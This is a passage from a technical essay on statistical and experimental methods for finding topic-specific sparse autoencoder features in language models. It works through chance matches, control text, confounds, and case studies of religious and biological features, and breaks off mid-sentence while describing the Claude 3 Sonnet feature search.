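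Subject matter seems to be easier to find than sentiment. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) measured Cohen's d for features in four diffusion language models, which refine all positions of a text together instead of writing from left to right. Features that distinguished sports news from business news had d values two to three times as large as those of features that distinguished positive from negative film reviews.

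F1 combines specificity and sensitivity into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

It is high only if both are high. Unlike the AUC, it requires a threshold above which a feature counts as present.

All these scores treat one feature at a time, whereas a k-sparse probe is a classifier that can use up to $k$ features. It estimates the probability that a text is on the topic from a weighted sum of the chosen features' activations. With $k = 1$, it amounts to a search for the best single feature. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) introduced this form of search for language models. Choosing the features is difficult because a layer of 512 neurons contains about 290 billion sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues first discarded neurons with small differences of means. They then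 either solved the remaining selection problem exactly, for small $k$, or fitted a probe to many neurons and repeatedly dropped those with the smallest weights.

Probes that use every neuron are an alternative to single features, but comparisons between the two depend on how each method combines information across tokens. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case in which the apparent advantage of autoencoder features shrank once the probe could also use the whole passage.

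Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, for any one feature, the correlation with the topic, the difference of means and the slope of a linear probe are the same quantity on different scales. These scores can rank features differently, but they all measure association in the same data, so a feature that does well on several of them has not passed several independent tests.

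### Good scores on rare topics

Researchers usually search with equal amounts of topic and control text, which makes features look more specific than they would be in ordinary use. For example, a feature that fires on 90 percent of topic passages and 5 percent of others would look specific in a balanced sample, but in ordinary text, where the topic is rarer, most of the passages it fires on could be about something else.

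| Test text | Firings on the topic | Firings on other text | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 topic passages, 1,000 others | 900 | 50 | 95% | 0.92 |
| 100 topic passages, 9,900 others | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0.26 |

The feature's AUC and sensitivity are the same in both rows. To reach a specificity of 90 percent when the topic makes up 1 percent of the text, the feature could fire on only about 0.1 percent of other passages. A small test can't establish a rate that low. If a feature doesn't fire on any of 100 control passages, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3 percent, which would give a specificity of only 23 percent. A few dozen control passages may be enough to find a feature, but showing that it is specific to a rare topic takes thousands.

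### Matches that arise by chance

A larger dictionary also contains more features that separate topic text from control text by chance. Suppose a researcher compares five topic passages with five controls, using a dictionary of 16,384 features unrelated to the topic. If each feature fires independently on any given passage with probability one half, the probability that it fires on all five topic passages and none of the controls is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. The researcher should therefore expect 16 features to separate the passages perfectly. Allowing up to one mistake on each side raises the expected number to 576.

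Most autoencoder features fire on far fewer than half of all passages. If each fired on 10 percent, the expected number of perfect matches by chance would be 0.1. But a feature counts as firing on a passage if it fires on a single token, so long passages raise the firing rate. Using more passages protects better against chance matches. With 20 of each kind, the chance of any perfect match would be about 1 in 67 million, even if every feature fired on half of all passages.

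Significance tests also select irrelevant features when many features are tested. *Cluster-Based Dimensionality Reduction by Nonparametric Distributional Screening* (2026) states that the expected number of irrelevant features that pass is at most their total number times the significance level, whether or not the features are correlated. At the usual 5 percent level, up to about 819 of 16,384 irrelevant features would pass on average.

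The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of features tested. Zhou and colleagues applied it to a Mann–Whitney test, which compares how activations on topic and control passages rank against each other. They set the overall level at 1 percent, which for 16,384 features would mean a threshold of about 6 in 10 million for each one. With five passages of each kind, no feature could pass. There are only 252 ways to divide ten passages into two groups of five, so a perfect ranking, with every topic passage above every control passage, would occur by chance 1 time in 252. A feature with a perfect ranking can pass only if there are at least 12 passages of each kind.

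Another approach is to measure how high the best feature scores when there is no concept to find. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, scored each dimension of a model's residual stream by how well its sign, positive or negative, separated the words for a concept from the rest of the vocabulary. Chance for a single dimension is 0.5. When they used random sets of 50 words instead of real concepts, the best dimension scored as high as 0.63 to 0.65, depending on the model, because it was the best of thousands. A best score of 0.64 could therefore come from selection alone, even though it is well above 0.5. Real concepts averaged 0.85 to 0.88.

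Shuffling the labels gives a similar baseline for any search. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses this method to compare a model's layers. It shuffles the labels among the texts, finds the best layer again, and repeats this many times. The real result is significant only if it beats nearly all the shuffled ones. For features, the researcher would repeat the entire search on each shuffle, including the choice of the best feature.

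A simpler check is to retest the features on new passages. Each of the 16 features that passed by luck in the example has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of separating a second set of ten passages, so on average 0.016 of them would pass again. Guo and colleagues, for example, chose features using 7,063 prompts and took all their measurements on another 1,755.

### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

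The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false match, but it can also reject many real ones. If a topic has dozens of features, a researcher may prefer to accept a few false matches and control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false matches among the features selected. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) controls this rate with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every feature a decoy.

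The decoys are artificial activations that have the same correlations with one another, and with the other real features, as the originals have. A computer generates them without using the topic labels, so a decoy can't tell the researcher anything about the topic that the real features don't. The next step is to fit one classifier to the real features and decoys together, with a penalty that keeps most of the weights at or near zero. Each feature then receives the statistic

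$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight on the feature and $\tilde{\beta}_j$ is the weight on its decoy. For an irrelevant feature, the two are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be below $-t$ as above $t$. The number of features below $-t$ therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant ones are above $t$. Write $n_-$ for the number of features whose statistic is $-t$ or lower, and $n_+$ for the number whose statistic is $t$ or higher. For a target rate $q$, the researcher uses the smallest threshold $t$ that satisfies

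$$\frac{1 + n_-}{n_+} \le q$$

and keeps every feature with $W_j \ge t$.

Enkhbayar applied the method to Pythia-70M, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. At a target of 10 percent, the method kept 129 of 512 features. With 129 features kept, the formula allows at most 11 features on the negative side of the threshold, because $(1 + 11)/129$ is 9.3 percent and a twelfth would raise it to 10.1 percent.

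The guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 10 percent of these particular 129 features could be false. It also requires decoys that match the real distribution of activations, but Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-curve model, and autoencoder features are zero most of the time. The test covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, which would probably exclude a feature for an uncommon topic.

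The method tests whether a feature adds information to what the others provide, so two features that nearly always fire together could both fail, even if both respond to sentiment. Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 percent of the features represent noise or spurious correlations therefore doesn't follow. Passing the test also doesn't show that a feature represents the concept, because a feature for a word that appears mainly in positive reviews would rightly pass.

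### Sparse probing and context neurons

Before sparse autoencoders became common, researchers ran this kind of search on individual neurons. In the most extensive early example, a 2023 study, Gurnee and colleagues looked for more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The properties included languages, programming languages, parts of speech and facts about people.

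Their clearest examples were context neurons, which fire on most tokens of one kind of text. They found one for French in the proceedings of the European Parliament, one for the programming language Go and one for US patent documents. They searched by mean activation, which can't distinguish a neuron for French from one that fires only on French nouns, so they also checked the activations token by token. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron fires on it only when the surrounding code is in Go. This suggests that such neurons help the model interpret words whose meaning depends on the context.

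Gurnee and colleagues also ablated the neurons, setting them to zero throughout each text. The model's prediction loss rose on text of the matching kind and hardly changed on other text. Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French by 8 percent in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and by 0.2 percent in the largest, which has about 524,000. A single neuron in a large model can therefore be an excellent detector of French while contributing very little to how well the model predicts French text.

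Even these neurons did not match their labels exactly. The French neuron also fired on French names in non-French text, and many of the programming language neurons stopped firing inside comments. When tested on a wider range of text, the neurons that had seemed to pick out athletes in a particular sport responded to words about the sport in general, except for the hockey neuron, which appeared to be a neuron for Canada.

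The method worked even less well for compound words. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that fired on phrases such as "prime factors" but not on either word in other pairings. They found many that separated these cases almost perfectly, but on ordinary text the same neurons fired on many different unrelated phrases. The neurons were polysemantic, and the control text ruled out the explanations the researchers had thought of but did not include the other phrases that activated the neurons.

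### Choosing the control text

The control text determines which explanations a search can rule out. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a search for an "is_politician" neuron. If the controls are names of other people, a neuron that responds to anything political will score as well as one that responds only to politicians, because the controls contain no political text. If the controls are random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will score almost as well, because few random words refer to people. A better set would include both non-politicians and political text that doesn't name anyone.

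A control set can contain too little of the text that would show a feature also responds to something other than the topic. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet less than half of its activations were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the score.

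Both results can be true. Suppose 0.4 percent of all tokens are in paper titles, 0.5 percent are in section titles, and the neuron fires on exactly these. In a test with 1,000 paper-title tokens and 1,000 random others, it fires on all the paper-title tokens and about 5 of the others, for a specificity of 99.5 percent. In the full text, paper titles account for 4 of every 9 firings, or 44 percent. Guessing what else might trigger the neuron and deliberately collecting that text is more efficient than adding more random tokens to the test.

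Recent searches differ a good deal in how closely their controls resemble the topic text.

| Search | Topic text | Control text | What the two share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winnicki and colleagues | Biology textbook | History and geology textbooks | Textbook prose |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Abstracts on expert-level virology | Abstracts on general biology | Format and broad subject |
| Zhou and colleagues | Sports news | Business news | News style |
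| Ma and colleagues | Questions with worked reasoning | General web text | Very little |

Control text that closely resembles the topic text rules out more rival explanations, but it also changes which features the search can find. If virology abstracts are compared with general biology abstracts, a feature for biology as a whole would fire on both and receive a low score. This comparison can find features specific to virology, while Winnicki and colleagues' comparison is better for finding features for biology in general.

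For some concepts, the control text can express either the opposite of the concept or its absence. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, contrast "This film is wonderful" with both "This film is awful" and "This film lasts two hours". The choice of control affected which directions they found, although their method produces sets of directions rather than single features. Subjects such as religion don't have opposites like this. An atheist essay is as much about religion as a sermon is, so using it as control text would penalise a feature that represents religion.

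Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also matched topics, writing emotional and neutral sentences about the same things. In all 40 combinations of model, concept and method, directions fitted to sentences that expressed sentiment or a political leaning preserved more of the sentiment or political contrast than directions fitted to neutral sentences on the same topics. The directions therefore reflected more than the topics of the sentences. A topic search instead needs passages that differ in topic but match in tone, length and format.

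### When something else separates the texts

Even a statistically reliable feature may be responding to some other difference between the topic and control text. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this unusually clearly with their own result in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. To find features of good reasoning, they trained a sparse autoencoder on one model's activations for 1,000 solutions that had earned a different model high rewards in training and 1,000 that had earned it low rewards.

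The two groups did not separate across the full dictionary. Their silhouette score, which is near 0 for overlapping groups and near 1 for distinct ones, was 0.005. When Nagilla and colleagues mapped the solutions using only the features that individually separated the groups, the score rose to 0.79. But they had chosen the features and measured the separation on the same data. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text had no features that met their selection threshold, and mapping the solutions using the 50 features that differed most between the groups gave a score of 0.02.

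They then tried to tell the high-reward solutions from the others without using the model's activations. A simple classifier based on the frequency of words and phrases reached an AUC of 0.75 on held-out text. A classifier that used only the solution's length, whether the reasoning section ended properly, and whether the final answer was in a box averaged 0.70, though this varied widely between runs. Ninety-nine percent of the high-reward solutions had a boxed answer, compared with 69 percent of the others, and their median length was 1,211 words, compared with 453. The features were mostly responding to whether a solution was complete.

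This check takes almost no effort and suits any search, but a topic search needs a different version of it. Word frequencies will always distinguish biology from history because the vocabulary is part of the subject. The check should therefore use cues unrelated to the subject, such as length, layout and punctuation. If these cues alone separate the topic text from the control text, the researcher should match the texts more closely before searching. *Excess Separability* makes a related correction by subtracting the accuracy achieved with such cues from the accuracy achieved with the model's activations.

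Individual words are harder to control for. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) describes a feature of a GPT-2 autoencoder that fires about equally strongly on different senses of 232 ambiguous words, among them "church", "kick" and "cell". A search using text about either religion or biology could find this feature. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) measures how much of a result comes from memorised words by giving every word a random grammatical category and retraining the probe. A probe that relies only on word identity would learn the random categories as easily as the real ones.

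Ma and colleagues offer a reason why sparse autoencoders might favour such cues. Suppose reasoning text always activates one direction for a cue word at strength 3, along with 100 other directions, which vary with the content, at strength 0.3 each. The 100 directions combined are as large as the cue, since $\sqrt{100 \times 0.3^2} = 3$. If the training penalty on activations has weight $\lambda$, an autoencoder with one feature for each direction minimizes its loss by lowering every activation by $\lambda/2$ and setting any that would be negative to zero. With $\lambda = 1$, the cue keeps an activation of 2.5, and the other 100 activations become zero. The argument does not apply if the concept has a stable direction of its own, which is what people running a topic search hope to find. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, not as a model of how autoencoders train.

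In those experiments, they took a few of the words or phrases that activated each candidate feature most strongly and inserted them into text that contained no reasoning. This significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the candidates, depending on the model, layer and dataset. That range includes features with small effects, and they counted the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words, which makes a feature more likely to qualify by chance. In their main experiments, 23 to 66 percent of the candidates showed a large effect.

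They then tested 248 of the features that had not responded to inserted words. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote texts that contained no reasoning but might still activate each feature. It also paraphrased the texts that activated the feature most strongly, to see whether the feature would stop firing. None of the 248 met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. The test was demanding, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and they did not show that any known good feature could pass. Even so, paraphrases and near misses directly test whether a feature responds to meaning or wording.

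Another remedy is to search with one kind of material and test with another. Nalagatla and colleagues gave models single words with no surrounding text, so layout, style and passage length could not influence the search. For each of 175 concepts, they recorded which dimensions of the residual stream had a consistent sign across 50 example words. On isolated words, these sign patterns separated concepts from the rest of the vocabulary with AUCs of at least 0.995. In running text, the average AUC was between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on the model.

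A pattern found by searching with isolated words might represent the words themselves rather than the concept. Nalagatla and colleagues therefore tested words with two meanings, only one of which belonged to the concept. The pattern matched more strongly when the word had the relevant meaning in 69 to 83 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This suggests that the patterns respond to meaning, though not consistently.

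## Religious text: telling the concept from the words

Religious text differs from most other text in subject, vocabulary and often style, so a feature that fires on scripture could be responding to any of these. The best-known example of such a feature comes from the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023.

### The "God" feature

In *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that feature 2663 in the dictionary he was discussing "represents God". The sentence that activated it most strongly came from the historian Josephus: "And he passed on to Sepphoris, as God sent a snow". The other top-activating examples also used the word "God". When the feature is active, it raises the probability that the next token will be "bless", "forbid", "damn" or "-zilla".

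All of this fits a feature for the word "God" at least as well. The Josephus sentence describes a journey in the snow, but it shares that word with the other examples. The four tokens can all come straight after "God" in English. A feature for the concept of God would probably promote religious vocabulary more generally, such as "prayer" or "Lord", and there would be no reason for it to promote "-zilla". Alexander noticed the problem and suggested that such a small model had too few features to separate the deity from the first half of "Godzilla". He guessed that the feature would split in a larger dictionary. A simpler explanation is that the feature responds to the token "God", whatever it refers to.

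Word features are also easy to find. Bricken and colleagues found many features that fire on a single token, seemingly on every instance of it. They thought this strange, because a model could get the same effect from bigram statistics, which describe how often one token follows another. They found single-token features even after shuffling the model's weights, which destroys whatever concepts the model had learned.

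A feature can also be defined by what it makes the model predict. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature that fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical text. It also fires on adjectives such as "special", apparently because a noun phrase tends to follow those too. If feature 2663 is also defined by what it predicts, it should fire on "heaven" as well, which people often follow with "forbid".

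None of this rules out a concept feature. In a model that processes mostly English text, a feature for the concept of God would also fire strongly on the word "God", so the top-activating examples would look much the same either way. Telling the explanations apart requires text on which they predict different activations.

### Text on which the explanations disagree

The table shows what each explanation predicts for six kinds of text.

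| Test text | The word "God" | The concept of God | Religion as a subject | Archaic style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psalm 23 in a modern translation, which says "the Lord" | Silent | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| "Godzilla", "Godfrey" | Fires | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| A modern essay on Allah or Vishnu that avoids the word "God" | Silent | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| A modern guide to Buddhist monastic life | Silent | Silent | Fires | Silent |
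| A modern Spanish prayer to "Dios" | Silent | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| A 17th-century farming manual that never mentions God | Silent | Silent | Silent | Fires |

The Buddhist text helps distinguish a feature for God from a feature for religion in general, because Buddhism has no creator god. Each test also needs its own control text. For example, a feature that fires on the Spanish prayer might be a feature for Spanish, in which case it should also fire on a Spanish recipe.

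A feature that responds to a list of religious words could still be mistaken for a feature for religion, since the essay, the guide and the prayer all contain such words. To rule that out, a researcher could test the feature on a description of a religious practice that uses no religious words, such as one of people who stop work five times a day, face the same way and kneel.

The researcher also has to decide how strong an activation must be to count. In their tests of reasoning features, Ma and colleagues compared each activation with the feature's maximum on the original passages. Off-topic text was a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half that maximum, and a paraphrase was a miss if it stayed below 5 percent. Activations between these thresholds counted as neither, so weak responses didn't determine the result.

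If a feature still fires when religious text is translated, that is strong evidence that it represents the concept rather than particular words, because "God" and "Dios" are different tokens with the same meaning. "Religion" is a poor test word because it is spelled the same in English, French and German. Failing the test is weaker evidence against a feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that some features work across languages while others are specific to one, so a feature that fires on English prayers but not Spanish ones could represent an English-only version of the concept. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used translations of the same sentences to find features tied to one language. Translated religious sentences could similarly be used to find features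 that stay active when only the language changes.

### Public features with religious labels

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists many features with religious labels. Language models wrote these labels from examples of text that activates the features. Feature 3130 in a GPT-2 dictionary has one label from GPT-3.5-turbo, "mentions of and discussions related to religion or irreligion", and another from GPT-4o-mini, "terms related to religious beliefs and freedoms".

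The feature can't detect discussions of any topic, because the autoencoder reads GPT-2's residual stream before the first attention block, when no information has moved between tokens. The stream at each token contains only that token and its position. If the feature fires on "religious" in "religious persecution", it will also fire on the word in "religious about flossing". It will miss any passage about worship that doesn't contain one of its trigger words. GPT-4o-mini's "terms" is more accurate, but "freedoms" probably came from phrases such as "religious freedom" in the examples, and the feature has no access to the next word.

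The feature's logit weights suggest that it responds mainly to the word "religious", which has a weight of 2.97. The next highest weight is 1.20, for "Rel". GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output, so this early in the model the logit weights mostly show which token's vector the feature's direction resembles.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied single-token features in six models and included the set of GPT-2 dictionaries that feature 3130 comes from. They counted a feature as single-token if, among other conditions, one word accounted for at least 60 percent of its 20 strongest activations. In GPT-2, 91 percent of these features were in the earliest layer. Only 64 percent of their automatic labels contained the word itself, so a feature whose label names a theme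 may still respond to a single word.

An effect on the output also doesn't show that a feature represents a concept. Cho and colleagues ablated single-token features and found that the model's score for the token dropped significantly in 178 of the 208 layers they tested across several models and dictionaries. A feature for the word "God" could therefore pass a test of whether the model uses it, even if the feature has nothing to do with theology.

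Features that respond to more than individual words seem to be more common deeper in a model. Ma and colleagues measured how much of each feature's total activation came from the 30 tokens that activated it most, and found that this share was lowest in the middle layers of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) similarly found that early layers capture words that mark a cultural identity, while later layers capture richer cultural meaning.

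The best evidence for concept features in a neighbouring subject, culture, comes from *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Zou, Jiao and Hu, 2026). They found features for particular cultures that stayed stable when they paraphrased the text or changed the task format, and removing these features selectively hurt performance on tasks that depended on culture. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, found no reasoning feature that survived their tests. However, paraphrase may be an easier test for culture because names tend to survive it. A paraphrase of a passage about Diwali will usually still contain "Diwali", so a religious version of the test should also remove the names.

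GPT-2 feature 1331, from layer 8, shows how hard it can be to separate a word from a theme. GPT-3.5-turbo labelled it "religious references and mentions of God". According to Neuronpedia, the ten tokens it promotes most include "Almighty", "bless" and "forbid", but also "frey", "father", "mother", "win" and "olphin", which complete Godfrey, godfather, godmother, Godwin and Godolphin. All ten can follow "God", which suggests that the feature responds to that word. But it fires on 0.666 percent of tokens, or about 1 in 150, and "God" is far rarer than that in ordinary web text, so most of its firings must be on something else. They could be on other religious text, as the label suggests, or on unrelated material, and only a sample of them would show which.

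Two features of a Llama-3.1-8B dictionary have almost interchangeable labels. GPT-4o-mini described one as "references to God or divine themes" and the other as "references to God and the divine in a religious context". On Neuronpedia, the tokens that the "divine themes" feature promotes include "send", "son", "damn" and "liness", as in godsend, godson, goddamn and godliness. Those that the "religious context" feature promotes include "win", "Almighty", "himself" and "forbid". The top token for both features is "frey", which does not obviously suggest a religious context. The lists may differ because the first feature responds mainly to "god" and the second to "God". Changing only the capital letter in a few sentences would test this.

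Logit weights are less useful when they don't match the label. A feature from layer 17 of the same model has the label "topics related to religious teachings and figures", yet the tokens it promotes on Neuronpedia include "fieldname", "inheritance" and "asset". These tokens neither support nor refute the label, because the model's many later layers could turn the feature into predictions about religion.

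The same difficulty affects feature 53794, from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled "Religious/legal texts". Its logit weights on Neuronpedia all lie between −0.07 and 0.07, and the tokens have no obvious theme. The label suggests that the feature may track a formal register, since scripture and statutes differ in subject but share "shall", numbered clauses and old-fashioned words such as "thereof". There are at least two other explanations. The feature could represent religious law, which fits both halves of the label, or it could be polysemantic and respond to religion and law separately. Four short texts would distinguish these hypotheses.

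| Test text | Formal register | Religious law | Religion and law separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| A commercial lease | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| A chatty explanation of kosher rules | Silent | Fires | Fires |
| An informal modern sermon | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| The official rules of a chess tournament | Fires | Silent | Silent |

### Religion and violence in five models

Uncertainty about what a feature represents matters more when researchers use features as evidence of bias. In *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, Simbeck and Mahran (2025) examined how five models represent Christianity, Islam, Judaism, Buddhism and Hinduism. They chose 12 or 13 keywords for each religion, such as "church", "mosque" and "Torah", and put them into short sentences of the form "This is a church". They made similar prompts from 12 words related to violence, including "terrorist", "bomb" and "massacre".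 For each prompt, they used Neuronpedia to retrieve the 20 most active features and the texts that activate those features most strongly.

To measure how coherently a model represents a religion, the researchers counted the features that the religion's prompts had in common. They then counted the features that each religion's prompts shared with the violence prompts. Because the totals differ between models, they also divided each religion's overlap with violence by the average for all five religions in that model and multiplied by 100, so a score of 100 is average.

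| Model | Features shared within a religion | Islam's overlap with violence | Other religions' overlap with violence | Islam's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 45–61 | 42 | 35–38 | 113 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 37–43 | 45 | 36–37 | 117 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16–17 | 22 | 17 | 122 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 36–43 | 28 | 24–27 | 110 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11–19 | 12 | 10–11 | 109 |

Simbeck and Mahran conclude that the models represent all five religions with similar coherence and that Islam has the strongest link to violence in every model.

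The evidence for coherence is weak because the study included no prompts about neutral objects, such as "This is a spoon". All the prompts have nearly the same wording, so features for that wording would recur whatever the keyword was. The figures suggest that this happened. In Gemma-2-9B, the Christian prompts share 17 features with one another and 17 with the violence prompts. If the features represented Christianity, the first number should be well above the second, though the two may not be strictly comparable because the paper doesn't specify how many prompts had to share a feature for it to count as common to a religion.

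Simbeck and Mahran argue that the fixed wording affects every category equally and so averages out. That is reasonable for comparisons between religions, but features that come from the wording could make the index understate the difference. Suppose that 30 of the shared features in Gemma-2-2B would also appear for a neutral word such as "spoon". Without them, Islam's overlap with violence would be 15 features and the other religions' 6 or 7, and Islam's index would rise from 117 to 179. We can't tell how large the association is without a neutral control.

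The religions differ by only a few features. In Llama, Islam has one more feature than each of three other religions, and in Gemma-2-9B-IT it has one more than Judaism. Still, Islam comes first in all five models. If the models were independent and the order random, the same religion would come first every time in only 1 case in 625. But three of the models belong to the Gemma 2 family, and all five received the same keywords, so a quirk in the word list could affect every result.

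The figures for Gemma-2-9B, the model with the highest index, are also inconsistent. Simbeck and Mahran report that all the religious prompts together activated 18 different features, but that the Islamic prompts alone shared 22 with the violence prompts. The two numbers can't both be right if they count the same features.

They also searched for 12 crime-related words in the texts that activate the religious features. Islam had the highest share of matching texts in the three Gemma models, and Hinduism had the highest share in the other two models.

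| Model | Islam | Highest among the other religions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6.88% | Hinduism, 7.13% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.02% | Christianity and Hinduism, 1.87% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.98% | Christianity, 2.77% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.46% | Hinduism, 2.65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.23% | Hinduism, 4.44% |

Keyword searches, like features, can pick up a word where the concept is absent. The keyword list includes "attack", "radical" and "shooting", which also appear in writing about chess, chemistry and photography. If many of the retrieved features respond to the wording of the prompt, many of the texts won't be about religion.

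The geographic analysis used the same method with lists of place names. Europe and North America came up most often for all five religions. Hinduism and Buddhism were most prominent in mentions of Asia, and Islam in mentions of the Middle East. Part of this result comes from the choice of words in the lists, since "Mecca" is both an Islamic prompt and a Middle Eastern place name. "Georgia" counts towards both Europe and Asia, although in American text it often means the US state. Simbeck and Mahran write in their abstract that the associations largely reflect where believers live, but in their discussion they attribute them to media visibility "rather than demographics".

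### What a shared feature can show about bias

Suppose a better-controlled study confirmed that "This is a mosque" and "This is a bombing" activate some of the same features. Counting the shared features would not show what they represent. A shared feature could represent violence, which would be evidence of a stereotype. It could also represent news reports from the Middle East, which mention both mosques and bombings. In that case, the model would have learned something about news coverage without necessarily treating Muslims as violent.

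Reading the features' labels wouldn't show whether they respond to the concept or to particular words, because a label depends on which examples the labeller saw. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, found a Gemma feature with the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" that often fired on heart valve replacements in hospital notes. The label fairly summarised the web text it was based on, but it didn't cover everything the feature responds to. A feature labelled "terrorism" could likewise respond to something broader, such as armed conflict or political crisis.

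Ahsan and Wallace looked for features that predicted whether a patient was Black or white from hospital discharge notes, only 4.3 percent of which mentioned race. The most predictive feature fired on "African American" and on conditions that are more common among Black patients, but also on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. They then raised this feature's activation and asked the model whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B and by 80 points in Gemma-2-9B. Raising a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the model's written explanations mentioned race.

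They chose how far to raise the feature partly by how many "yes" answers this produced, so the size of the effect is probably overstated. The feature may also represent gunshot wounds as well as race. If so, raising it may add information about violence directly, which would change the answers even if race had no influence on them. Changing only the stated race in the notes would distinguish the effect of race from that of violence.

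The same experiment would work for religion. A researcher could increase the activation of one of the shared features and check whether the model's judgments of a person described as Muslim become harsher. The researcher could then change only the person's stated religion and compare the answers.

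## Biological text: telling subject matter from format

A feature that fires on biology papers raises the same doubts as one that fires on scripture, with the complication that some biological text isn't prose. A page of a genetics paper may contain a string of DNA letters, the stock phrases of scientific writing, a discussion of living things and the vocabulary of one field. At least four kinds of feature could therefore fire on the page, and researchers could tell them apart by testing them on other texts.

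| Test text | DNA strings | Style of biomedical papers | Biology as a subject | Immunology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATTACAGGCTTAAC | Fires | Silent | Either | Silent |
| The conflict-of-interest statement from a medical paper | Silent | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| A children's story about a caterpillar turning into a moth | Silent | Silent | Fires | Silent |
| A chatty explanation of how vaccines work | Silent | Silent | Fires | Fires |

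The entry "Either" is there because people could reasonably disagree about whether a bare sequence is text about biology.

A feature for DNA strings need not respond to a sentence such as "This gene helps the liver break down alcohol", because different tokens are likely to come next in the two kinds of text. The DNA feature in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model promotes letter combinations such as AGT, which helps predict the rest of a sequence but would worsen predictions in the sentence about the liver. Likewise, a feature that promotes words like "protein" would not help inside a sequence. A model can also improve its predictions of DNA by learning that sequences use four letters, without knowing what genes do. A larger model might connect sequences with prose about genes, for instance because papers often name a gene and then print its sequence, but a researcher would have to test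 for that.

### Concept-level features and the invariance test

A feature is concept-level if its firing depends on the topic and is invariant to everything else, meaning that it stays the same when the wording, the language or the medium changes. Suppose a feature $f$ fires on a topic passage $x$, and $\theta$ is the activation that counts as firing. Then the test has two parts:

$$f(g(x)) > \theta \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(h(x)) \le \theta$$

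Here $g$ is any rewriting that keeps the topic, and $h$ is any rewriting that changes the topic but keeps as much of the form as possible. The second part is needed because a feature that fires on all text would pass the first.

For immunology, $g$ could turn a research abstract into casual speech or translate it into Greek. It could also replace the story of one patient's flu jab with a general essay on how bodies recognise germs, or replace the text with a picture of a white blood cell engulfing a bacterium. The rewriting $h$ could keep the abstract's layout but change its subject to reinforced concrete, or keep the word "immunity" but make the passage about diplomats.

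Few real features will keep firing through every rewriting of a text, so listing the changes that didn't stop a feature from firing is more informative than giving it a pass or a fail. A feature that fires on immunology abstracts in five languages but never on casual speech depends on style but not on language.

The most careful worked example comes from computer code. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. One feature fired when the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" in a Python program. To check whether it was specific to Python, they tried similar bugs in C and Scheme, and it fired on those too. To check whether it detected typos in general, they put "rihgt" into a request for walking directions, and it did not fire. It also fired on division by zero and on a function called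 with an invalid input, so it was not limited to typos in code. Each test text ruled out one rival explanation, and the walking directions served as $h$. The researchers concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of code errors, though they suspected that other features cover further kinds.

### How the Claude 3 Sonnet study searched for features

Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. Bricken and colleagues had found shallower features in a one-layer model. Some, for example, predicted a biology noun after "the" in biological text, so they depended on the subject matter but did not activate on most of the words.

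With millions of features to choose from, Templeton and colleagues looked for particular concepts by running short prompts:

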